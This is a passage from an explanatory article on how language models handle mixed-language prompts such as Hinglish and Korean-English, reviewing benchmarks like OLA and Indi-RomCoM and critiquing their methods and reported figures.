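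A model can cheaply produce 64,000 synthetic mixed questions, each with a known answer. Synthetic data can also include the same question with and without mixing, which is rare in natural messages. For training, though, real mixed text seems to be better. In their survey, Sheth and colleagues cite HingBERT, a language model trained on real Hinglish, which did better on Hinglish tasks than general multilingual models. They also warn that synthetic text may lack cultural nuance.

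Benchmarks built from natural text can leave out lightly mixed sentences. *COMI-LINGUA* (Sheth, Beniwal and Singh, 2025) contains Hindi-English sentences from news sites, official archives and earlier datasets, each labelled by three bilingual annotators. It has 125,613 entries across five tasks, in both Devanagari and Roman script. To ensure enough mixing, the researchers kept only sentences from their web collection that scored at least 9 on the 100-point Code-Mixing Index. This filter would remove a 12-word Hindi sentence with one English word, which scores 8.3, even though such light mixing is common in ordinary Hindi.

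The five tasks are labelling the language of each word, identifying the matrix language, tagging parts of speech, finding named entities, and translating. Without any examples, GPT-4o identified the matrix language almost perfectly, with an F1 of 98.1. It scored only 70.1 on tagging parts of speech, well below an older specialised program's 88.2. A model could label every word of the boyfriend query correctly without recognising whether the writer wants to inform her parents or win them over.

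### What "intent" means in a dataset

Computer scientists use "intent" in a much narrower sense than the everyday one. The survey describes intent classification as inferring what a speaker wants from a conversational request, mainly for dialogue systems and assistants. A related task, slot filling, extracts the details needed to carry out the request.

In the made-up phone request "Kal subah 7 baje ka alarm set karo" ("Set an alarm for 7 tomorrow morning"), the intent is to create an alarm, and the slots are the day and the time. The same scheme might label the boyfriend query with the intent "ask for advice" and the slots "parents" and "moving in". Those labels would be correct, but they would fit whether the woman was announcing a decision or hoping for permission.

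This narrowness suits an assistant, which has to choose among a limited set of actions. It also makes labels easy to check, since two annotators will rarely disagree about whether somebody wants an alarm. But a high score on such a task is little evidence that a model understands requests where the hard part is working out what the writer owes to whom.

In some of these datasets, culture appears as a source of disagreement rather than as a label. In the XNLI task, annotators decide whether one statement follows from another. Sheth and colleagues report that annotators persistently disagreed over such decisions in datasets built from real mixed-language conversations, and that their interpretations depended partly on culture. In an invented example, a daughter in a film says that she will "talk to Papa first". One annotator may infer that she is asking for his consent, and another only that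 she is being polite. Keeping a single correct answer for each item discards this difference.

### Sarcasm in Hinglish headlines

Detecting sarcasm comes closer to reading a person's intention, because the literal meaning is not the intended one. In February 2026, Majumder and Sen tested this in *Small Wins Big* with headlines from The Onion, an American satirical site, and HuffPost, a news site. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn the headlines into Hinglish, with Hindi words in Devanagari. Half of the 2,344 test headlines were sarcastic, so guessing would score about 50%.

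| Model, with no examples in the prompt | English | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 69% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 | 66% | 58% |
| Mistral | 61% | 53% |

All four models did worse in Hinglish, and Llama 3.1 did no better than chance. Phi 4 did best, but it labelled about 84% of the Hinglish headlines as sarcastic. It caught nearly all the real sarcasm but also marked most of the ordinary news as satire.

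A much smaller model, DistilBERT, reached 84% after Majumder and Sen trained it on 18,760 English headlines and then on 2,342 Hinglish ones. This shows that a little training on the right kind of text can be very effective. However, the comparison with the large models is not fair, because they had at most a few examples in the prompt. DistilBERT may also have learned to recognise the style of The Onion, which would not help it with sarcasm in personal messages.

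The only labels are "sarcastic" and "non-sarcastic", so they don't record cultural assumptions. Culture still affects the results, because most of the jokes are American. One headline describes a "crave case" from White Castle, a hamburger chain, handcuffed to somebody's wrist. Gemini's translation kept most of the English and added a Hindi ending. Two annotators checked 350 translations, including some from a second dataset, and found 15% unsatisfactory. Majumder and Sen attribute much of the trouble to American expressions with no natural Indian equivalent.

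If a model misses that joke, the cause could be the mixed grammar, unfamiliarity with White Castle, or a poor translation. Unfamiliarity with the chain can't fully explain the drop in performance from English to Hinglish, since the English version requires the same knowledge. But the comparison can't separate the effect of mixed grammar from that of translation errors. Majumder and Sen plan to use sarcasm from Indian sources, which would remove much of the translation problem and test whether a model understands jokes that Hinglish speakers actually made.

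### Which tasks and languages researchers study

In a survey published in July 2026, Sheth and colleagues cover 327 studies and more than 80 languages. They searched three databases up to October 2025 and selected from about 500 papers, so the survey is broad but not exhaustive.

The most mature work is on basic tasks, such as identifying the language of each word and tagging parts of speech. Conversation, safety and reasoning have received much less attention. The performance gap between mixed and unmixed text also widens as tasks get harder, from about 4% for language identification to over 33% for reasoning-heavy tasks. These figures combine different models and datasets, so they don't predict how any particular chatbot will perform, but they suggest that success on the well-studied tasks will overstate how well models handle harder requests.

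Sheth and colleagues cite an earlier count in which over 72% of code-switched speech datasets and 92% of social media datasets included English, so little is known about mixtures without it, such as Ukrainian with Russian. Hinglish, Spanglish and Taglish all contain English, but only Hinglish and Spanglish recur throughout their survey.

According to the survey, systems trained on mixed text from one region often fail on text that mixes the same two languages in another region. A single benchmark score for "Hindi-English" would hide this difference. The survey lists tasks on intent, sentiment and wordplay related to sarcasm, but none that tests whether a model can work out which family or social norms a writer takes for granted.

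### When a model marks the answers

Open-ended answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice ones, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. Mohamed and colleagues chose their mixing method this way. In a blind comparison of samples from two methods, GPT-4o preferred the one that relied on Claude alone. This preference is some evidence of fluency, but the CodeMixQA ratings show why bilingual readers' opinions matter.

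Qwen3 30B graded the CodeMixQA answers, including its own. Winata and colleagues compared its grades with GPT-4.1's and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is reassuring for questions whose answer is a known date or name, but it would be much less so for advice, because two models trained on similar text can agree while sharing the same bias.

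Sheth and colleagues report that model judges often give higher marks than people do, especially for languages with little training data and for non-Latin scripts. This could reverse the ranking of two answers if the judge inflates scores more for one language or script than for another. For example, a judge that is more lenient towards Devanagari could rank the formal Hindi answer to the boyfriend query above the relaxed Hinglish one, even if its advice is no better.

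A direct check would start with two pieces of advice, one clearly better than the other, each written in English, Hindi and Hinglish. A sound judge should prefer the better advice when both are in the same language, and also when one is in English and the other in Hinglish, whichever of the two languages the better advice is in. Bilingual readers would need to confirm that the versions give the same advice, because a translation that turns "tell them" into "ask them" would change what the judge is assessing.

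## Experiments on which language the model answers in

The writer of the boyfriend query didn't name a language for the answer, so someone who understands the query still has to choose one. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, examined 335 conversations mixing Korean and English in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Users stated the language they wanted in only 45 of them, about 13%, and many of those were translation requests. In the other 290, the model had to infer the language.

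That count doesn't show how much the other users cared which language they got. To find out, Oh and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, released a benchmark called OLA (Output Language Alignment) in January 2026. It consists of mixed-language prompts for which native speakers agreed on the language they would want in reply.

### Earlier tests with one language at a time

Researchers had already studied models that answer in the wrong language, but mostly with prompts that didn't mix languages. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages. Some of its prompts call for an answer in the language they are written in, while others ask for a different one with an instruction such as "Respond in Hindi". Cohere's Command R answered in the right language 99.0% of the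 time on the first kind of prompt and 74.1% of the time on the second.

An answer passes that test if every line is in the right language. The benchmark also has a stricter word-level score, which *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) describes. This score covers only answers that pass the line test. If the language has a non-Latin script, an answer fails when it contains a stray English word. A Devanagari answer to the boyfriend query that kept "boyfriend" in Latin letters would fail, even though the user's own query contained that word.

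Models improved quickly on unmixed prompts. Nie, Schmid and Schuetze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3 8B often slipped into another language, usually English, while its successor Llama 3.1 8B almost never did. But a mixed prompt adds a second candidate for the answer's language, so a model that stays in one language throughout its answer can still pick the wrong one.

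### How OLA determines the right answer

OLA has two settings. In the Simple setting, a prompt is a single question in one language with nouns from another, such as "Hello. What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?" The Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise". The grammar is English, so the model should answer in English. Oh and colleagues started with 299 unmixed prompts and had GPT-4o replace some nouns and noun phrases while keeping the word order.

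In the Complex setting, the instruction is in one language and the text it refers to is in another. One prompt has an English passage about random sampling followed by a Korean question asking whether an AI wrote it. The model should answer in Korean, the language of the question, because the user wants to learn something about the passage. If the user asks in English for the next part of a Korean news article, the model should also answer in Korean, because the article is in Korean. Generally, the model should answer requests to explain or summarise in the language of the instruction, and requests to edit or continue in the language of the text.

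Six people checked these expectations. Three were native English speakers and three were native Korean speakers, and all had at least a basic command of the other language. They imagined having written each prompt and chose English, Korean or "either" as the language they would expect an answer in. Oh and colleagues kept only the items on which at least two annotators agreed. That left 258 Simple prompts with English grammar, 279 with Korean grammar, and 1,110 Complex prompts made from 111 templates.

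The annotators also rated how much an answer in the wrong language would bother them. "Trivial" meant they wouldn't try again, "uncomfortable" meant they would accept the answer but specify the language next time, and "critical" meant they would reject it and ask again. They rated over 92% of the Simple prompts and over 90% of the Complex templates as uncomfortable or critical. These percentages combine the two ratings, so they don't show how often annotators would have rejected the answer.

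To score a model's answer, a program identifies the language of each sentence and takes the majority. A Korean technical term in an English answer therefore does not lower the score. Editing tasks need an extra step, since a model may introduce a Korean draft with an English line such as "Here is the revised draft". GPT-4o separates the draft from the introduction, and a manual check of 652 of its decisions found five errors.

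### A lean away from English

Oh and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025, and three models with 32 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, EXAONE 4 and OLMo 3.1. The models answered in the right language 60.9% to 85.8% of the time in the Simple setting and 57.9% to 68.0% of the time in the Complex setting. When the prompt stated the language, all five were nearly perfect, so they could write in either language but often failed to infer which one the user wanted.

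These scores are worse than they look. Because the two kinds of task are almost equally common, a program that always answered in Korean would get about half of the Simple prompts and half of the Complex prompts right. The weakest models scored only about ten points higher.

Averaging also hides that the errors occur mostly on prompts with English grammar. The models almost always answered correctly in Korean when the prompt had Korean grammar and English nouns, but they also often answered in Korean when it had English grammar and Korean nouns and they should have used English. Oh and colleagues repeated the Simple test with Chinese and Indonesian and found the same pattern. This table gives the share of English-grammar prompts that each model answered in English.

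| Model | Korean nouns | Chinese nouns | Indonesian nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.2% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 71.7% | 79.4% | 44.4% |
| EXAONE 4 | 49.0% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 54.3% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

When the sentences instead used the other language's grammar with English nouns, GPT-5.1 scored between 97% and 100% for all three languages. EXAONE 4 had the lowest score of any model in this condition, 74% in Chinese. On English sentences with Korean nouns, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worst and Qwen 2.5, a model from 2024, did best, so general ability did not guarantee a good score.

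Most of the answers in the wrong language were in that language from the first sentence, and the models rarely switched to the right one. A few answers began in the right language and then switched to the wrong one. For example, when asked in English about advances in 인공지능 ("artificial intelligence"), GPT-5.1 began "Here are some of the most influential AI" advances and then wrote its headings and explanations in Korean.

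A more familiar complaint is that models do the opposite and unexpectedly revert to a dominant language such as English. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide for people who build models for mixed text, warns of this, and tests with romanised Indian languages have found it too. Oh and colleagues tested no Indian language, so the OLA results can't predict how a model would answer the boyfriend query. The model could plausibly answer in English, even for the version with Hindi grammar.

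### What the models seem to go by

Oh and colleagues looked for factors other than grammar that might determine which language the model answers in. They examined the prompts with English grammar and Korean nouns, because prompts with Korean grammar got Korean answers over 99% of the time, which left little variation to explain. They found two surface cues.

Answers were more often in English when a larger share of the prompt's characters were Latin letters, and more often in Korean when a larger share were Hangul, the Korean script. All the models were also significantly more likely to answer in the language of the prompt's last word, even when that word belonged to a short inserted phrase with no grammatical importance. The language of the first word had no such effect.

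The question about warm-up sets contains conflicting cues. Only 7 of its 49 letters and syllable characters are Korean, which favours English, but it ends with 운동 ("exercise"), which favours Korean. Counting characters also understates the amount of Korean, because each Hangul character stands for a whole syllable. For example, 운동 has two characters and "exercise" has eight.

Both findings are correlations, and the cues overlap, since a prompt with more Korean in it is more likely to end in Korean. A cleaner test would keep the words and change their order:

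> What is the reason for doing warm-up sets before the main 운동?

> Before the main 운동, what is the reason for doing warm-up sets?

These constructed questions have the same meaning, grammar and share of Hangul. If a model answered the first in Korean and the second in English, and the difference persisted over repeated runs, only the word order could be responsible.

Script can't be the whole explanation. Indonesian uses Latin letters, as English does, yet GPT-5.1 answered in English for only 16.9% of the English sentences with Indonesian nouns. According to *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the grammar of a mixed question does affect a model's internal state, even if it doesn't reliably determine the answer's language.

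Some of the lean towards Korean seems to come from the later stages of training. A base model has only learned to predict text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Oh and colleagues compared base and finished versions of Qwen and OLMo. Training on preferences shifted the models towards answering in Korean, so they did better when Korean was the right language and worse when English was. The shift was smaller in models also trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Oh and colleagues suspect that the training data contain too many mixed-language prompts with non-English answers, which is plausible, but they didn't inspect the data.

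The same training seems to have made the models' Korean less stable. On Korean-grammar prompts, 0.24% of the OLMo base model's answers contained characters from an unrelated script, compared with 10.25% of the final version's. In one answer about Liberation Day, OLMo wrote part of the Korean word for "colonialism" in Cyrillic letters. The answer still counted as Korean because the score depends on the language of most sentences. Other answers were in correct but unnatural Korean, with awkward transliterations of English words or overly literal translations.

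### Asking the model to think first

As an obvious remedy, Oh and colleagues told the models to decide which language to use and briefly explain the choice before replying. They wrote the instruction in the prompt's matrix language, which should have made the right choice easier.

Most models did substantially worse in the Simple setting when they thought first. In the Complex setting, thinking first improved most models' results when English was the right language and worsened them when Korean was, while GPT-5.1 got worse on English and better on Korean. Gemini 3 Pro was the main exception and benefited from thinking first.

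The explanations show that most of the errors came from the choice of language, since on average over 92% of answers were in the language the model had just chosen. One model was much less consistent on Korean-grammar prompts, answering in its chosen language only 58.7% of the time.

### Giving the model the rule

Oh and colleagues next put the rule into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In it, they explained how to identify the matrix language and told the model to answer only in that language. For Complex prompts, they explained when to follow the language of the instruction and when to follow that of the text. A longer version also included four worked examples. The table shows the share of English answers to English-grammar prompts with Korean nouns.

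| Model | No rule | Rule | Rule and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 45.7% | 48.5% |

(The figures without the rule are up to 3.5 points higher than those for the same models in the comparison of three languages. The two sets of results probably come from slightly different collections of prompts.)

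The rule almost completely fixed the problem in Gemini 3 Pro but made Qwen 2.5, which had been the best of the five models, much worse. Worked examples made Qwen 2.5 worse still and eliminated GPT-5.1's improvement. A company that tested such a prompt on one model and then used it on another could easily make the problem worse.

The effects were smaller for Complex prompts with a Korean instruction and an English text. With the rule and examples, EXAONE 4 rose from 67.5% to 77.3%, while OLMo 3.1 fell from 77.8% to 66.1%. Gemini 3 Pro lost three points with the rule alone but gained slightly with the examples added.

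Gemini 3 Pro's 96.5% is impressive, but it measures something different from the 21.7%. Without the rule, the model has to guess what the user wants. When the system prompt supplies the principle behind the marking scheme, the model only has to identify the matrix language. The high score shows that Gemini 3 Pro can analyse the grammar of a mixed sentence and act on the result, but not that it understands why somebody would want the answer in that language.

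The rule would also work badly for many Hinglish speakers. It forbids mixing languages in the answer unless the user explicitly asks for it, so a model that followed it would answer the Hindi-grammar boyfriend query in unmixed Hindi. That would be the wrong register for the writer in the earlier example, who wanted the same mix she had used.

### Training on preferred answers

The third remedy is to train the model further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the model more likely to produce the preferred one. Oh and colleagues made 1,079 pairs from Simple prompts, each with a preferred answer in the matrix language and a rejected one that was not. They sampled both answers from OLMo 3.1 itself. When the model didn't produce a suitable answer on its own, they told it which language to use, then left that instruction out of the training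 data.

The training helped, although the paper's figures are inconsistent. For English-grammar prompts with Korean nouns, the January version's results table shows a rise from 57.4% to 66.3%, about nine points, while its text gives a rise from 54.3% to 62.1%, about eight points. The table's figures correspond to 148 and 171 correct answers out of 258, but no whole number of correct answers out of 258 gives the text's exact figure of 62.11%. The text may therefore describe a different set of prompts, perhaps the set used to compare three languages, where OLMo also scored 54.3%.

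The model also improved on English sentences with Chinese nouns, although it had seen no Chinese in this training. It went from 32.5% to 49.1% according to the table, or to 48.0% according to the text. In the abstract of the July 2026 version, Oh and colleagues still conclude that the method "substantially reduces misalignment".

One of the Complex results got worse. Scores on prompts with an English instruction and a Korean text fell from 47.9% to 43.8%, or about 22 more wrong answers out of 540, while scores on those with a Korean instruction and an English text improved from 77.8% to 84.0%. The fall might come from the training pairs, all of which rewarded answers in the language of the question's grammar. A user who asks in English for edits to a Korean letter wants the letter to stay in Korean, and the pairs contained no such cases. Oh and colleagues discuss the improvement but not the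 decline.

Even after training, about a third of the English-grammar prompts with Korean nouns failed. The tests also measured only which language the model answered in, and a model could improve at that while getting worse at other things. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *TLPO* that methods such as DPO, which reward or penalise whole answers, can damage a model's general abilities. They propose training at the level of individual tokens instead, to keep the model in the intended language. For a mixed prompt, someone would still have to decide which language that is.

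### Does the user want the matrix language?

OLA's Simple setting assumes that people want answers in the matrix language of their question. Annotators mostly agreed, and the assumption is reasonable for "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트?" But in a pilot for the benchmark, Oh and colleagues found little agreement on prompts such as "Write an essay about...", because whether the word "essay" was in English or Korean could change the language annotators wanted. The researchers turned these requests into questions, which made the benchmark more reliable but removed a common kind of prompt for which the assumption may fail.

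OLA also excludes prompts on which the annotators disagreed. This is reasonable because a benchmark needs right answers, but it limits OLA to the clearer cases. OLA therefore can't be used to measure how often a real mixed-language message would leave a reasonable person unsure which language to answer in. In those cases, a model might do best to ask the user.

The choice of annotators also matters. Oh and colleagues recruited six annotators through a notice board at their own institution, all native speakers of one language with at least a basic command of the other. An English speaker with basic Korean may reject a Korean answer because she would struggle to read it. Someone who grew up with both languages could read either answer comfortably and might prefer a mixed one. The annotators could say only which language should dominate, not how much mixing they wanted. *Controlling Language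 Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) observes that users may take mixed answers as a sign of incompetence, but that automatic rules can't distinguish a mistaken switch from a legitimate foreign word.

For Chinese and Indonesian, no panel of native speakers confirmed the expected language. Oh and colleagues themselves checked the prompts' grammar and applied the rule. GPT-5.1's 8.8% therefore means that it rarely answered in English, the matrix language, when given English sentences with Chinese nouns. It is weaker evidence that the other 91% of its answers would have annoyed people who might write such sentences.

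Those people may also be rare. Oh and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o for mixing Korean into English included the example "Explain 일반적인 오해 about your 주제" ("Explain a common misconception about your topic"). An English speaker who knows little Korean would have no reason to write 주제 for "topic". A Korean speaker practising English might do so if she forgot the English word, but she could want an answer in English for practice or in Korean for easier reading. It is much easier to imagine someone who wants an English answer inserting a word such as 애교, a childlike style of charm associated with Korean pop stars, because English has no ready equivalent.

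Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 still chose the wrong language for more than three quarters of the prompts that used Korean nouns in English grammar, where annotators had confirmed which language they wanted. Training a model to always answer in the matrix language would give it a good first guess, but it would also need to account for other details of the request that suggest a different language.

### What the answer's language reveals about its culture

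OLA's scoring program checks only the language of the sentences, so a Korean answer to an English question is not evidence that the model adopted Korean norms. In one of the system prompt's worked examples, the user asks, in English with Korean nouns, what to wear to a funeral and what the etiquette is "in the U.S." An English answer that described Korean funeral customs would pass OLA's test but be useless, while a Korean answer that described American customs correctly would fail, even though it might help a Korean visitor to the U.S.

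The experiments on remedies also don't show whether the model's cultural assumptions changed. When the rule made Gemini 3 Pro answer in English instead of Korean, its references and advice may have changed too, or it may have given the same advice in English. Most of the questions that Oh and colleagues print, such as the one about warm-up sets, would hardly reveal a change in norms. An experimenter could test for such a change by making the same model answer the boyfriend query in Hindi and in English, then asking bilingual readers whether both answers gave her parents' approval the same weight.

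The language of a question can override an explicit statement of who the user is. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) describes models that were instructed to treat the user as British. When the user asked an ambiguous everyday question about literature, the answer was often Shakespeare if the question was in English but Cervantes if it was in Spanish. The whole question changed language in this comparison, so the result doesn't establish what a few inserted nouns would do.

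OLMo's answer about Liberation Day may be a weak example of the same thing. The question, written in Korean except for the holiday's English name, asked what the day means in various cultures and countries. OLMo correctly answered in Korean, and its first example was Korea's own holiday on 15 August, which marks the end of Japanese rule in 1945. The Korean wording may have led OLMo to list Korea first, but this is a single answer, and Korea is a natural example in any language. Asking the same question in English many times would show how often Korea comes first without the Korean wording.

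## Tests of register, and studies of what users want back

An answer can be in the right language but the wrong register. Under OLA, formal Hindi in Devanagari would be an acceptable answer to the Hindi-grammar boyfriend query, although its writer typed in Latin letters and used English for "move in". Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) set a stricter target in *Indi-RomCoM*. They told models to keep to the language and script of a mixed prompt, and counted how often the models fell back on standard English.

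### The Indi-RomCoM benchmark

The benchmark starts from 700 English items, 100 for each of seven tasks. In three of the tasks, the model completes a word analogy, solves a school maths problem or splits a complicated question into simpler ones. In the other four, it decides whether a product review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether one statement follows from another, or whether a message is toxic. Das and colleagues mixed each item separately with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil at three levels, which gives 8,400 prompts, all in Latin letters.

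Claude Sonnet 4.6 mixed the languages by replacing English words with Indian ones. At the level labelled 25%, it replaced only terms central to the task. At 50%, it also replaced connectives such as "but" and concrete nouns such as "police". At 75%, it also replaced small grammatical words and whole predicates, so that most sentences would have an Indian structure.

Every prompt ended with "Please respond in the same language and script as the input." In pilot runs without that line, all the models answered in English, however mixed the prompt was, though Das and colleagues give no figures for the pilot. Their published rates describe models told to match the user, an instruction people rarely add when they type a Hinglish question into a chatbot.

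The Register Defection Rate is the share of answers that revert to standard English even though the prompt was code-switched. Indi-RomCoM counts an answer as a defection if a language-identification program labels more than 70% of its words as English. For each model, the table lists average accuracy on the plain English items and on the most heavily mixed ones, then the defection rate at each level of mixing.

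| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, 75% level | Defection, 25% level | Defection, 50% level | Defection, 75% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 61.2% | 31.4% | 35.8% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 54.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.3% | 44.3% | 48.3% | 53.7% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.3% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 49.6% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1% | 47.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
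| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 50.5% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 3B | 37.2% | 19.7% | 77.8% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 43.3% | 60.6% | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43.4% | 40.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 43.3% | 60.6% | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.3% | 32.9% | 99.9% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 29.5% | 33.8% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 95.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 58.0% | 51.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
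| Qwen 3.5 9B | 49.7% | 43.3% | 60.6% | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Gemma E2B | 43.0% | 40.7% | 78.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Gemma E4B | 48.0% | 44.5% | 74.8% | 81.3% | 84.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 38.6% | 32.9% | 10.4% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Tamil-Llama 7B | 26.9% | 27.4% | 16.6% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Sarvam 30B | 64.2% | 56.1% | 22.4% | 26.8% | 29.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model in both conditions. It lost 7.5 points in all, 5.3 of them at the lightest level of mixing. Mistral 3B lost almost half its score. Only Tamil-Llama and two Qwen3 models did better on mixed text, and all three had done poorly in English. Across models, accuracy was highest for Hindi mixtures and lowest for Gujarati ones.

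The three models with the lowest defection rates, Airavata, Tamil-Llama and Sarvam, are the ones trained specifically for Indian languages. But the ability to keep the register was largely separate from the ability to answer correctly. Llama 3.1 70B answered almost entirely in English, yet it was about 18 points more accurate than Airavata on the most heavily mixed prompts.

Das and colleagues also put three worked examples in the prompt, which raised Claude's accuracy at the 75% level from 61.2% to 67.6%. They attribute such gains mainly to models keeping the register better on the classification tasks. But three examples also raised Claude's score on plain English, from 68.7% to 74.6%, so most of the benefit probably came from seeing how to do the task.

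### What counts as a defection

The prompts contain much less mixing than their labels of 25%, 50% and 75% suggest. Das and colleagues measured the mixing with their own version of the Code-Mixing Index, which is the proportion of replaceable English words that Claude had swapped for Indian ones. A sentence with every such word replaced scores 1 on this version, whereas the usual index gives 0 to a sentence in a single language. They aimed for 0.35 to 0.60 at the middle level and 0.60 to 0.85 at the top level. The averages were 0.25, 0.29 and 0.36 from the lightest level to the heaviest, so only the lightest met its target.

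The averages also hide large differences between tasks. At the 75% level, the index is 0.09 for product reviews, 0.15 for maths problems and 0.98 for toxicity. The toxicity figure is odd because, according to the paper's appendix, Das and colleagues never mixed the toxic messages, so it must describe the text around them, such as labels and explanations.

The measure counts any answer with more than 70% English words as a defection, so an answer can fail even when it matches a lightly mixed prompt. If Claude replaced about a quarter of the words in a prompt, an answer in the same mixture would be about 75% English and would fail. In four of the seven tasks, the average prompt is more than 80% English even at the top level. One Tamil prompt from the middle level reads "Foldable type of microphone with mic marrum micro sd card slot". Its only Tamil word is *marrum* ("and"), so a comment on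 the microphone in the same style would fail.

The boyfriend queries show the same flaw. Three of the 16 words in the Hindi-grammar version are English, so an answer that copied its mixture would pass easily. In the English-grammar version, 13 of the 15 words are English, so an answer that copied that mixture would fail.

The rate also counts errors in only one direction. A model that answered a lightly mixed prompt in pure Hindi, or in Devanagari, would not count as defecting, although it would miss the register just as badly. Airavata's low rate may therefore mean that it matches its users well or that it uses too much Hindi. Three of the tasks ask only for a number, such as 1 for a positive review, and the definition has no rule for the language of a digit.

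Even counting English words is hard when everything is in Latin letters. One of the Hindi prompts ends "General May ke daftar mein the", where "the" is the Hindi word for "were". In *IndicTalk*, Gawande and Singh (2026) built a collection of mixed conversations in nine Indian languages. They required a minimum Code-Mixing Index for the versions in Indian scripts but not for the romanised ones, because they considered word-by-word language identification unreliable in romanised text.

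In a further Indi-RomCoM experiment, Das and colleagues trained two Llama models on romanised mixed text, after which about 86% of the models' answers matched the expected ones exactly. The results table still lists 99.9% of the answers as defections, because it counts any word made of basic Latin characters as English. The paper's definition for the main results uses a language-identification program instead. If some of those main results also came from this character-based count, however, the rates near 100% would show only that the models had used Latin letters.

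The table also appears to contain a copying error. Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3.5 9B have identical figures throughout, which is hardly possible for three different models. Removing the two duplicates leaves 17 sets of results, which matches the number of models given in the paper's conclusion, although the rest of the paper says 19.

Despite these problems, there is still some evidence of a pull towards English. As the prompts contained more Indian words, faithful answers should have contained less English, and the rate should have fallen. Instead, it rose in 13 of the 19 rows of the table, including those for Claude and Gemini. The pilot also suggests a pull towards English. However, the exact rates are unreliable, and ranking models by them could place a model that mirrors its users below one that uses too much Hindi.

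### Why models lean towards English here and away from it in OLA

In OLA, models often answered in Korean, Chinese or Indonesian when the grammar of the prompt called for English. In Indi-RomCoM, most models answered in English even when instructed to match the prompt. Together, these results are inconsistent with models having one general default.

Script may help explain the difference. Oh and colleagues found that models answered in English more often when more of the prompt was in Latin letters, and the Indi-RomCoM prompts use only Latin letters. But OLA's Indonesian results showed that Latin letters alone don't make a model answer in English.

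A narrower version of the explanation could still be right. Indonesians normally write their language in Latin letters with standard spelling, so models have had plenty of such text to learn from. Hindi newspapers and books use Devanagari, and romanised Hindi has no standard spelling. A model might therefore reply readily in Indonesian but fall back on English instead of writing romanised Hindi, which is less familiar. An experimenter could test this by asking the same Hinglish questions in both scripts and checking whether the Devanagari versions get fewer English answers.

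The matrix language explains part of the disagreement over which answers are correct. At the lightest level of mixing, Das and colleagues kept the English sentence structure. Under OLA's rule, such prompts should be answered in English, so many of the "defections" at that level would have been correct. But grammar doesn't explain what the models did. In OLA, they often didn't answer in English when the prompt had English grammar, and in Indi-RomCoM, most of them used more English as the prompts became more Indian in structure.

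The kind of task may matter more. OLA's Simple prompts resemble things people ask a chatbot, such as why people do warm-up sets. Indi-RomCoM consists of exercises with fixed answer formats, which probably appear in training data far more often in English than in romanised Gujarati. A prompt that looks like an exam might therefore lead a model to answer in English. Das and colleagues publish the defection rate only as an average over all seven tasks, so their results can't confirm this.

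The two benchmarks also tested different models. Qwen 2.5 is the only family in both, and the sizes differ. Of OLA's five models, it leaned most strongly towards English when the embedded nouns were Korean. GPT-5.1, which leaned heavily away from English, is not in Indi-RomCoM, where the only OpenAI model is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations older.

The wording of the instruction probably contributed too. When Oh and colleagues named the language they wanted, all their models were nearly perfect. Das and colleagues asked for "the same language" as an input that contained two. A model can follow "answer in Korean" without analysing the prompt, but to match a mixture it has to work out the proportions and reproduce them.

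The most plausible explanation of this evidence is that an unfamiliar written form and an exam-like task push models towards English, while in ordinary questions a few words of a language with a well-established written form push them away from it. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that models default to English or that they avoid it. A fair test would give the same models the same everyday questions, with no instruction about language, in mixtures of English with Korean, Indonesian, Hindi in Devanagari and Hindi in Latin letters.

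### Choosing which words to mix

A model could mix languages to the right degree and still choose the wrong words. Hindi speakers can often choose between a Hindi verb and an English one followed by a form of *karna* ("to do"), as in "admit karna". Both are grammatical, but they don't always sound equally natural. Choudhary, Jindal and colleagues (2026) compared which verb people and models preferred in 30 such pairs in *Do LLMs Model Human Linguistic Variation?*

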